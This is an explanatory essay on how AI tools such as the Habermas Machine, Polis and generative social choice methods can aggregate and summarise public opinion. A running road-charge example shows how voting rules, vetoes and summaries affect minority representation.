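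If each man decides about his own reading, then nobody reading the book ranks above Prude reading it, because Prude doesn't want to. Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, because Lewd does want to. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition puts those two options in that order. The result is another cycle:

nobody reads it > Prude reads it > Lewd reads it > nobody reads it.

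Some critics reply that rights determine who gets to choose and should not be part of a ranking of outcomes. This is a reasonable account of rights, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If each man makes his own choice, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

Comparing Prude's and Lewd's welfare doesn't help either. Sen argues that Prude has a claim to decide what he reads because it is his own life, and that this claim would be no weaker if Lewd felt more strongly. He says people have to decide how much priority to give each principle when the two conflict, taking into account the trade-offs that those affected would accept.

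The road-charge table avoids this problem because it counts only each household's own money and time. An advisor that asked residents which option they preferred overall could run into it, since some might back Buses because it would stop a neighbour from driving to a casino. If enough people have such preferences, a policy can have unanimous support and still interfere with choices that most of its supporters think a person should make alone. An advisor should ask people for their reasons before treating their support as decisive.

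### Values that may not fit on one scale

Some philosophers think certain values have no correct exchange rate. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Neither option seemed better to him, but they weren't equally good either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

If the two options were exactly equal, making one slightly better would settle the matter. But the student would still be torn if he learned he could contribute a little more to the war than he had thought, so his options are not exactly equal. Wang and most philosophers who work on the subject think even perfect information would not make this choice easy. If they are right, there are no correct weights for an advisor to find. A minority thinks there is always a right answer and people just don't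 know it, in which case a good enough advisor could in principle find the correct weights.

In the majority's view, a perfectly accurate AI would not settle the matter. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) assumes an AI that draws correct conclusions from all the available data, and argues that even this AI can't determine the rational choice if the person's values don't already do so. It can still help the person reflect and commit to an option.

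An advisor could show only the Pareto frontier. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019) does roughly this for liver transplants in the United States. Letting donated livers travel farther gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but livers deteriorate on the way. The paper compares policies by deaths, transport distance and time, the share of livers that travel by air, and how much access varies between regions.

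Researchers used a simulation based on past patient records to test hundreds of liver allocation policies of seven general types. One type ranks patients across the country by medical urgency and subtracts a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone has set the penalty, the rule produces a single ranking for each liver, so the hard question is how large the penalty should be. The researchers plotted which policies were on the frontier and left the choice among them to policymakers.

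There is a good case for this restraint. If the simulation shows that one policy causes more deaths than another without making access any fairer, no sensible person would choose it. But the simulation cannot show how many extra deaths would be acceptable in exchange for fairer access. A researcher who used a formula to settle that question would be making a moral decision for patients without their knowledge.

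All four road-charge options are on the frontier, so an advisor that only identified the frontier would give the mayor back the same list. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* observes that societies choose among such options out of practical necessity, even if the process is disorganised. A hospital can't wait for philosophers to agree before using a donated liver, and a city that can't decide on a road charge has No charge in the meantime. According to *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, the US transplant network began a major overhaul of its rules in 2018, using a tool that let it explore the frontier and the trade-offs between policies. The network still had to choose a policy, and since March 2023 it has allocated all lungs from deceased donors under one designed with this tool. Simulations suggested that this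 policy would reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20%.

### Narrow the choice without a single weight

Wang suggests a way to choose among the options on the frontier without treating one set of weights as correct. The AI would contain several scoring rules, each with a different but defensible set of weights. It would prefer an option if every rule ranked it first, and report that the choice is hard if the rules disagreed. An AI with only one scoring rule can't identify hard choices this way, because its rule always produces a winner or an exact tie. Wang is mainly concerned with AI systems that make decisions themselves, and presents the method as an idea that engineers have yet to test, but the arithmetic is easy to apply to advice.

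Suppose the council considers any weight from 1 to 2.4 defensible for the drivers with no alternative. Buses leads at the lower end and Exemptions at the upper end, so the choice between them depends on the weight. A small improvement to one option wouldn't settle it, as it would in a near-tie. If Exemptions became $1 a year better for every household, Buses would still lead at a weight of 2 and Exemptions at 2.4. But Rebate and No charge don't lead at any weight in the range, so the advisor can tell the council that, judged by weighted totals, only two options remain.

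The council should set the range of weights, preferably before it sees which options each weight would favour, because if the AI sets the range, it has made much of the decision. A wide range may fail to eliminate any option, and a narrow one can hide a serious disagreement. Setting a range is still easier than agreeing on a single number, and residents can see which views the council has ruled out.

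If the council cannot decide between Buses and Exemptions, it could toss a coin. Wang thinks that is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it would be a poor way to treat people who stand to lose $550 a year. The council could also ask households to vote. Two options cannot produce a cycle, and if each household voted according to its group's average, Exemptions would win by 60 to 40. The advisor should then remind the council that Rebate would have beaten Exemptions by 75 to 25 and was missing from the ballot only because of the range of weights the council chose.

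## Decide whether to seek one statement that everyone can accept

If the council can't agree on weights and doesn't trust a vote, it could ask residents to agree on a statement. Software can draft one from their written opinions and revise it in response to their criticism. Their agreement would not show that a policy benefits them, so the council should decide what it wants the statement for before drafting begins.

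### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known software of this kind is the Habermas Machine, a system of language models from Google DeepMind. Its designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, proposed that rational people will reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

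A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long. One language model uses the opinions to draft 16 group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The software does this four times to produce four finalists. The participants then rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their rankings.

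Next, each person privately criticises the winning statement. The software uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too. Finally, participants choose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

The predictions therefore eliminate 60 of the 64 drafts in each ranking, and people see only the other four. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who include several of the designers, acknowledge that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. A draft that such a person would have liked could be eliminated before anyone reads it. One remedy they suggest is to show people the predictions and let them correct mistakes.

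### What the 2024 study found

The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 adults in the UK. In one experiment with 439 people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each group to act as a human mediator and paid a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

These mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. A city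 should care more about those two qualities than about clarity.

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided, by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group that split four to one scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three main experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the change. However, groups seemed to converge similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that having a mediator matters more than whether the mediator is an AI.

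The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group discussing the road charge in this way could come to agree on a mistaken forecast.

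To measure the weight the machine gave minority opinions, the researchers used software to estimate how far each group statement leaned towards "agree" or "disagree". People on the less popular side made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

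This is good evidence that the critiques help people who are outnumbered. But the study defined a minority by its answer to a yes-or-no question, regardless of how much its members had at stake. In the road-charge city, the five drivers who would lose $550 a year under Buses are part of a majority, because 60 households would lose from it. A statement could fully represent the opponents of Buses without mentioning these five.

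### Why the voting rule matters

The weight of 0.36 is an average over many groups. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that an average guarantees nothing to a minority in any particular group. They doubt that the Schulze method is the right way to choose a statement of common ground, because it follows even slight majorities.

The road charge shows what can go wrong. Suppose each of the four finalist statements supports one of the city's options, and every household ranks the statements by how their options would affect its group on average.

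| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus riders (40) | Buses | Rebate | Exemptions | No charge |
| Flexible drivers (35) | Rebate | No charge | Exemptions | Buses |
| Drivers with no alternative (25) | No charge | Exemptions | Buses | Rebate |

The Schulze method handles the majority cycle among these options by comparing chains of wins. A chain's strength is the smallest majority in it. No charge beats Buses directly with 60 votes. But Buses beats Rebate with 65 votes and Rebate beats No charge with 75, so the chain from Buses to No charge has a strength of 65. Since 65 is more than 60, Buses ranks above No charge. It ranks above Exemptions for the same reason. It also ranks above Rebate, because its direct win has 65 votes and the strongest chain from Rebate to Buses has a strength of 60.

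Buses therefore wins, although it leaves 60 of the 100 households worse off than No charge. The rule is sensible because every option here goes against some majority, and Buses goes against the smallest. Buses overrides 60 households, while Rebate would override 65 and either of the other two would override 75. That may be a reasonable way to settle a vote, but it is a poor reason to tell the mayor that residents have found common ground.

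### Give minorities a veto

Chooi and colleagues propose a standard called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. It lets a group of voters rule out options in proportion to the group's size. Suppose a coalition contains a share *t* of all voters. It can block an option if there is a set of other options that

- every member of the coalition prefers to the blocked option, and
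- makes up more than 1 − *t* of all the options.

The core is the set of options that no coalition can block. A coalition of 30%, for example, can block an option only if it prefers more than 70% of the options to that one. With four options, the coalition sizes needed to block an option are as follows.

| Options that the whole coalition prefers to the blocked one | Share of voters it needs |
|---|---|
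| Three | More than 25% |
| Two | More than 50% |
| One | More than 75% |

Flexible drivers are 35% of households and rank Buses last, so they can block it. Bus riders are 40% and can block No charge in the same way. Drivers with no alternative rank Rebate last but can't block it, because they are exactly 25% of households and the rule requires more than 25%. Exemptions also narrowly avoids being blocked, because 75 households prefer Rebate to it and blocking it would take 76. The core therefore contains Rebate and Exemptions.

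One household can change this result. If a bus rider moved to a night shift and became a driver with no alternative, only Exemptions would remain. If a night-shift driver instead became a bus rider, only Rebate would remain. An advisor that uses this rule should report how close each option was to being included or excluded, as it would for a close forecast.

The veto also protects people only from the options they like least, not from losses. It excludes No charge, the only option that leaves no one worse off, because bus riders want something better. Like any rule that uses only rankings, it ignores the size of each loss. Exemptions leaves the same 60 households worse off as Buses does, but by much less.

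### Who writes the list of options

A veto that depends on a share of the options also depends on how many times each option is listed. The next table shows which options survive if the city's AI produces different lists of statements, assuming that households treat two wordings of the same option as interchangeable.

| Statements on the list | Options in the core |
|---|---|
| One for each option | Rebate, Exemptions |
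| The same four, plus a second wording of Rebate | Rebate |
| The same four, plus a second wording of Exemptions | Exemptions |
| One from each household, supporting its favourite | Buses |

In the second row, for example, Rebate makes up two of the five statements, or 40%. The 75 households that prefer it to Exemptions can block Exemptions when Rebate makes up more than 25% of the list, so they now can. An AI could settle the choice between these two policies by writing one more draft.

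The last row is more worrying, because drawing statements from randomly chosen voters sounds fair, and Chooi and colleagues do something similar in their experiments. In this city, 40% of the statements would then support Buses, 35% Rebate and 25% No charge. Flexible drivers could no longer block Buses, because they would have to prefer more than 65% of the statements to it and would prefer only 60%. The veto core would contain only Buses, the option the Schulze method chose.

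The Schulze method ignores exact duplicates, which is one reason the designers of the Habermas Machine picked it. Chooi and colleagues reply that ignoring duplicates can be dangerous. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insult wins under the Schulze method if a slight majority prefers it, but just over 1% of voters could block it under the veto rule. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. For the road charge, the council could require one statement for each option and publish the list before anyone ranks it.

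### How the rules performed in simulations

Chooi and colleagues tested how often the choice of voting rule matters by creating groups of 100 simulated voters with varied backgrounds. A language model wrote a statement for each voter on topics such as abortion and policing, then ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. Each voting rule was given only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers scored the winning statement by the smallest share of voters that would have to be left out of every coalition's count so that none could block it. A score of 0 is best and means that no coalition could block the statement even with all its members counted.

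On abortion, a veto rule scored 0.0008 on average. The Schulze method did more than ten times worse, at 0.0108, but that still amounts to only about 1% of voters. Choosing the statement with the most first places scored 0.0865, which was worse than choosing at random. In the road-charge example, Buses scores 0.10 when each option has one statement. That example is much harder than the typical simulated case, though real disputes about money may resemble it more closely than simulated opinions do.

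A larger problem appeared when the researchers asked a model to write a common-ground statement itself instead of holding votes. The model did fairly well with a mixed population, but not with simulated conservative voters. After it had read 20 of their opinions, its statements on abortion scored 0.23 (lower is better), worse than the 0.18 for a statement chosen at random. Descriptions of the voters improved the score to 0.11, while the veto rule scored 0.0013. An official who pastes residents' letters into a chatbot and asks for common ground may therefore get a text that suits the general public better than the people who wrote the letters.

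The veto rule can be simple to run. The software picks a voter at random, removes that person's least favourite remaining statement, and repeats until one is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that this works for a population of any size if there are enough statements. For a 95% chance of a score no higher than 0.1, their formula gives a figure of about 10,800 statements, far more than the 16 in each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections. The formula has to cover the worst possible case, but 20 statements were usually enough in the simulations.

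### The case against aiming for agreement

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal, and a better voting rule doesn't address their objection. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasises agreement and reduces people's role to writing and rating opinions in private. Participants also had no say over the questions. A language model generated them from examples, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments.

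Choosing the question can influence the outcome more than choosing the answer. If the city asks, "How should we spend the revenue from a road charge?", it has already excluded the option No charge. All 100 households could then endorse a statement about better buses, including those that would prefer No charge.

Some critics doubt that Habermas would have approved. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe raises concerns about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whose moral views it includes and what idea of rationality it assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe as arguing that Habermas did not want people to organise deliberation around reaching consensus. This is a fair objection to naming the machine after Habermas, but the machine can still be useful.

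Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, is more concerned about the effect on participants. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, he warns that the system could become "not a deliberation tool, but a consensus machine". People who argue face to face may come to trust or respect each other, and the 2024 study did not measure whether its participants did. Sætra also worries that people will criticise a statement less if they think a computer is neutral. The participants wrote critiques when asked and usually preferred the revised statements, so a formal step for criticism may reduce this danger, but it can't replace a face-to-face meeting between a bus rider and someone who works nights.

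The broadest objection comes from *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, in which Wichers argues that a system that optimises for agreement is built on the assumption that people ought to agree, which is itself a political question. Wichers draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If he was right, politics can manage these conflicts but not resolve them, and one merit of democracy is that the losing side can keep arguing and win later. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe similarly argues that citizens should resist the drive towards consensus.

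The drivers with no alternative can use a recorded objection at the next election. If they instead endorse a statement, perhaps because its wording is vague, their opponents can cite it as a reason to call the matter closed.

Wichers prefers tools that feed disagreement into politics, such as the chatbot used by Team Mirai, a new Japanese party. The chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions from voters and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, but a significant minority doubted the tax cut that other parties were promising. The party, not the software, chose to represent that minority, and voters could reject its choice in the election. Team Mirai won 11 seats.

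The objection is a persuasive reason not to let such a machine make decisions, but it doesn't justify refusing to use one at all. A referendum also sets a rule in advance, that the larger side wins, and human mediators usually aim for agreement too. The important difference is whether people can challenge the rule and the result, which depends on what the city does with the statement.

### The designers' reply

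In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that people can find common ground without sharing an opinion. They can accept claims for the sake of a discussion without deeply believing them. Common ground can also take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives a council an agenda for its next meeting. People may also accept a result they dislike because they think the process was fair, as the losers of the referendum on Rebate did.

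They want people to treat the machine's statements as proposals they can criticise, change or reject, and do not intend the machine to make binding policy. They also say that users can adjust the voting rule. An earlier version of the system used rules ranging from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied participant.

This answers the criticism that such software has to hide disagreement. A sentence that describes a dispute accurately can win support from both sides. But the 2024 version learned to write statements people would endorse, and nothing in that training requires it to mention a dispute if a vaguer sentence would be more popular. An adjustable rule also leaves open who adjusts it, so the council should set the rule in public before the first draft.

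The designers also concede that participants might misstate their views to influence the statement, and that nobody yet knows whether people would take part in good faith when real money is at stake. They add that a system that seeks endorsement might produce short, bland statements in large groups.

Tessler and colleagues suggest dealing with large groups in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the software would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. If residents of the road-charge city sat at random, about 60% of the tables (0.95<sup>10</sup>) would include none of the 5% who lose $550 a year under Buses. These drivers' concern would therefore start with support at only a minority of tables and could disappear as the software combined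 the tables' statements, so someone would have to look for it at each stage.

Some of these risks may be worth accepting because good deliberation is slow and rare. The designers cite the public consultations that reshaped how the United States allocates donated kidneys. Patients and doctors praised the result, but it took 20 years. A quick, imperfect round of statements may be better than no consultation, as long as the city doesn't present it as a decision by the public.

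### When to use one statement, and what to attach

A single agreed text is most useful when people need a document, such as a contract, a joint letter or the instructions for a traffic study. It can also help with a policy choice if it rules out at least one option. For example, "No group should lose more than $100 a year on average" rules out Buses and Rebate. Everyone in the city might endorse "We need a fair and effective transport policy", but that sentence is compatible with all four options, so it wouldn't help the mayor choose.

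Before residents endorse a sentence like the second one, the advisor should show them which options it excludes. Bus riders might like the principle until they learn that it rules out their two favourite policies. If they then withdraw their support, the city has avoided a false consensus. If they still support it, the city has learned that they accept the principle even though it excludes those policies, but it still has to choose between Exemptions and No charge.

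A single statement works poorly when the dispute is only about who pays. If a night-shift worker can't afford $200 a year, rewording the statement won't change that. In such disputes, the advisor should report the different positions and leave the choice to people with the authority to make it.

Zaghouani proposes several safeguards for group statements. Each statement would include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved and at least one criticism from a minority. Readers could trace each clause to the contributions behind it, and the software would test these links by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause changes. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresents them, people from underrepresented groups would get extra challenges, and no statement would be final until people ratified it. The design still needs testing, but a city could adopt the line about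 conflicts and the minority criticism now, without new software.

When using the statement for policy advice, the advisor should also present the table of gains and losses, the exact question participants answered, who chose that question, and the voting rule. The advisor should report the number of participants and the level of support in each affected group. Suppose every bus rider and flexible driver endorses a statement, along with five of the 25 drivers who have no other way to travel. Overall support is 80%, but support in that last group is only 20%.

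If that group rejects the revised statement too, the advisor should report the rejection and stop redrafting. Another 64 drafts might well include one that the drivers would sign, but they would probably sign it because it left out the charge.

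## Report the range of public views

If a city's residents can't agree on one statement, the city can still tell the mayor which views they hold and how many people hold each. Software can help by grouping people by how they vote on short statements, or by writing a few statements that together cover what people think.

### Group people by their votes

Polis is free software that governments in Taiwan, Finland, the UK and elsewhere have used for consultations. The organiser writes opening statements of up to 140 characters, such as "The charge should not apply at night." Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to statements, but they can add their own for others to vote on. The software records each vote as 1, −1 or 0 in a grid with a row for every person and a column for every statement. It then places people who voted alike close together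 on a map and divides the participants into groups.

The results highlight the groups, the statements each group most agrees with, and the statements that win support across groups. Wichers points out that less popular and more divisive views become less visible. Small groups can disappear completely. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis consultations with almost seven million votes and notes that the software can report only two to five groups.

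Suppose the road-charge city runs a Polis consultation with ten statements. The five drivers who would lose $550 a year under Buses vote like the other 20 drivers with no alternative on nine statements, and differ only on the tenth, "This charge would make me look for another job." Polis would almost certainly put all 25 drivers in one group. Only the five, 20% of that group, agree with the tenth statement, so it would not be among the group's most popular, and the mayor might never read it.

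The organiser also affects the result by choosing the opening statements, deciding which new ones to accept and inviting the participants. In the consultations Gelauff studied, participants had access to less than half of the statements people had written. People who vote early and leave never see statements added later.

Even the number of groups Polis reports depends partly on the software. Each time Polis recalculates the groups, it starts from the previous grouping, so nobody can reproduce the published groups from the votes alone. Press coverage and research papers often lead with the number of groups as if it were a finding about the public. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis after voting closes.

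The word "consensus" can also mislead. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association near Amsterdam that stopped using Polis after one trial, partly because of data protection concerns. Its leader thought the statements that Polis had linked as a consensus were unrelated in substance. People can vote the same way on statements about parking and parks without agreeing on a plan for either.

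Polis still has a great advantage over an AI summary. People vote on sentences other people wrote, so nothing rewords their views. The method also works for very large groups. Aufstehen, a German political movement, used it with 33,547 participants. But there may be better ways to choose which statements to show. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary that used a method from social choice theory than by Polis's summary.

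### Write a statement for every large group

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines voting theory with a language model that can write new statements. The method turns many written opinions into a short list of statements, which may contradict each other. The aim is to give every large enough group of like-minded people a statement that represents it.

Suppose *n* people take part and the list has *k* statements, so each statement represents *n* ÷ *k* people. The software searches for a statement and a group of that size for which the group's least satisfied member is as satisfied as possible. It assigns the group to that statement, then repeats the search with the remaining people.

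The method guarantees that no group of at least *n* ÷ *k* people is ignored. A group is ignored if all its members rate the statement they were given below some level, such as "excellent", but would all rate the same possible statement at or above that level. The next table applies this to the 100 households, assuming the members of each group agree with one another.

| Statements on the list | Smallest group with a guarantee | Groups that qualify |
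|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34 households | Bus riders, flexible drivers |
| 4 | 25 households | The same two, plus drivers with no alternative |
| 20 | 5 households | All of these, plus the five who lose $550 |

If the software wrote four statements, one would be for 25 bus riders, one for 25 flexible drivers, and one for the 25 drivers with no alternative. The fourth would have to suit the remaining 15 bus riders and 10 flexible drivers, so it might be vague.

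The guarantee requires only that at least one of the 25 drivers gets a statement they rate highly enough, because the other 24 are then too few to count as an ignored group. It protects at least 16 of the 40 bus riders, because leaving out 25 of them would create an ignored group. In practice the software should do better than this minimum, since it is designed to satisfy whole groups.

The guarantee also assumes that the model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out what happens when the model makes mistakes. If its statements attract only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group must be 1.25 times as large to have a guarantee. With four statements, that means 32 households, so the drivers with no alternative would no longer qualify. The city could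 protect them again by asking for five statements.

A revised version of the 2023 paper includes a trial on abortion policy. One hundred US residents described their views at length, and the software, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 of them to each statement, choosing the matches that gave the highest ratings. Of these 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

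However, giving GPT-4o all the responses and asking for five statements worked almost as well, satisfying 78 people to the same degree and leaving three less than well represented. The more elaborate method is easier to defend because it comes with a standard that anyone can check. Boehmer and colleagues found larger differences between the methods in four other tests. In one, based on a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, 13% of the alternative statements they tried revealed an ignored group when a single prompt had written the list, compared with 5% when their method had. In another, on reviews of a contraceptive, the figures were 65% and 19%. A language model judged in place of the participants, so these tests are weaker evidence than the trial on abortion.

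Boehmer and colleagues also divide the report's length among views in proportion to how many people hold them. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the majority view would get 90% of the words, because two statements of equal length would make the disagreement look even. This rule fairly reflects how many people hold each view but ignores how much they have at stake, so the five drivers would get eight words in a 160-word report.

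### What AI summaries leave out

Most officials will probably paste the responses into a chatbot and ask for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* tested how well this works. The researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, to 300 Americans, then had 18 language models summarise between 10 and 300 of the answers at a time.

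To score the summaries, the researchers recruited another 4,500 people. Each person wrote an opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score each summary, from 0 to 1, against every opinion it was based on.

Software identified the opinions least like the rest, and the summaries represented these minority opinions worse than the others by about 0.036 on average. The gap for randomly chosen opinions was about 0.001. The shortfall is small, but it is only an average. The summaries may have covered every unusual opinion slightly less fully, or covered most of them well and omitted a few altogether, which would be much worse for the people whose opinions were omitted. The scoring model is also imperfect, so part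 of the gap could come from its errors on unusual opinions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the average gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, from one small enough to run on a phone to GPT-5, so greater ability alone had not removed it.

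In a follow-up on two of the questions, the researchers asked 1,000 people per question whether their opinion differed from most people's. Those who said yes were also less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. Surprisingly, this group overlapped by less than 10% with the people who held unusual opinions. The five drivers might belong to neither group, because someone who loses $550 can write a letter that uses the same words about cost as someone who loses $50.

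Summaries improved as the models read more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off, so a city with 3,000 letters can't assume that a model will make good use of them all. The paper's appendix tested two models on 500 and 1,000 comments and found that the order of the opinions had no consistent effect, although the introduction lists order as a source of bias.

Order mattered more in summaries of parliamentary debates. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates. Another model tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. Two small models left out many speakers from the middle of a debate entirely, and two Claude models favoured early speakers. GPT-5 showed the least bias. This may help explain why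 the study of public opinions found no pattern, since it used a smaller version of GPT-5 for one of its order tests.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias, but summarising in stages did. In this method, the model summarises each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), keeps two or three quotations, and then combines the results. This made a speaker's place in the debate matter less for all five models. Speakers of less widely used languages were still represented less faithfully, although poor translations and the scoring method may account for some of that. Most models also still included more of what left-of-centre parties had said.

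Working in stages can also make a summary worse. Connor examines a 2023 experiment in which the developers of Polis had Claude sort comments from Bowling Green into topics, summarise them, and then write statements likely to win consensus from its own summary. One of Claude's statements was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". The residents' own most popular statements were much more pointed. They voted 446 to 14 for competition between cable companies and an end to price gouging, and 509 to 23 that officials connected to a project should not vote on it. Connor observes that Claude's versions left out these conflicts and mostly gave responsibility to a general "we" instead of the local government.

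This was an old model, and nobody asked residents what they thought of its statements, but the contrast with the parliamentary study is still useful. The first stage of that study recorded what each speaker wanted, with quotations. Claude's summary listed topics on which residents agreed but left out what they had agreed. A city that summarises in stages should keep each person's request, and whom it is addressed to, until the final stage.

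AI does worse when it speaks in place of the public. When US agencies invite comments on proposed regulations, different groups raise different concerns. Industry groups may focus on costs, for example, and unions on safety. *DOCKET (2026)* found that comments written by language models did not reproduce this range. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience.

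*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from a website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. Opinions that agents wrote from a stored profile were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a city should ask people directly about the road charge instead of having an AI guess their views from what it knows about them.

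Other evidence favours AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy (2026)* simulated lawmakers from six Swiss parties discussing 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. Short AI-written statements generally covered more of the range of views within a party than the party's own press releases did. This was an easy test for the AI, since the lawmakers were simulated and a press release is supposed to make a party look united. Still, people also leave out dissent, often on purpose.

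### Collect views, then choose openly

An advisor can report many views, but a politician usually has to side with some of them. In 2026, Team Mirai, the Japanese party with the chatbot, publicly sided with voters who doubted the promised cut to the consumption tax. Their doubts were reasonable, since the tax helps fund social programmes and Japan's public debt is more than twice its yearly output. According to Wichers, the party won over three million votes, almost 7% of the total, and more than double the seats it had aimed for.

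The result doesn't show that the chatbot won the election or that its users were a representative sample of voters. People who talk to a new party's chatbot are probably unusually interested in politics or technology. But the party could discover that the doubters existed without a representative sample, and it did not claim that everyone agreed with them.

Voters could see which side the party had taken, but they could see less of how its chatbot worked. Team Mirai later published parts of the code, which included a list of blocked terms that limited the chatbot's answers on some issues. The chatbot also ran on Claude, which has its own restrictions, set by Anthropic. Wichers could not establish whether the party knew about the specific blocked words. A city that collects views this way should publish any such list before the consultation starts, because residents can't tell from a report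 which subjects the chatbot avoided.

### Decide what to leave out

A report that lists every opinion is hardly more useful than the pile of letters. The mayor won't read 3,000 positions, and may pick whichever one supports a decision already made. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation (2026)* offers two measures that help shorten the list. One is the share of selected opinions that repeat each other, and the other is how far the least-covered opinion is from everything selected. An advisor can remove the repeats first, then show an official the least-covered opinion and ask whether it belongs in the report.

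Fringe views are harder to report. Suppose one resident writes that the charge is a plot to track people's movements. Giving this a full paragraph would make it look like a major position, but leaving out every rare view would also leave out the five drivers. The city could include a position if at least 5% of participants hold it, or if anyone who holds it would lose more than $300 a year. The report would then include the fear of a plot only in a count of other views, unless several people shared it, in which case the mayor should be told.

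Any such rule gives people a reason to cheat. One person with a chatbot can write 500 letters in different styles, and *DOCKET* notes that better style and framing can help comments get past filters, so the city should count verified people instead of letters. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes platforms that limit how often each person can comment, which also stops a few enthusiasts from dominating the discussion. Neither measure stops residents from exaggerating their losses, so the city should check large claims against toll records or work schedules where it can.

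### Check the report with the people in it

The report should state how many people hold each position, because "some residents" could mean three people or three hundred. It should also give the group's share of the population. Suppose 200 households reply to the city's consultation, and ten of them have no alternative to driving. Such households make up 5% of the replies but 25% of the city, perhaps because people who work nights are asleep during the meetings. Reporting only the 5% would make the group seem much smaller than it is.

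The strongest objection should appear in the words of someone who holds it, so that it isn't reduced to "concerns about cost". An AI can suggest a few quotations, but the objectors should choose among them, since a model may select a polite letter over a convincing one. The person quoted should also agree to it, because a night-shift worker, for example, may not want an employer to recognise the quotation.

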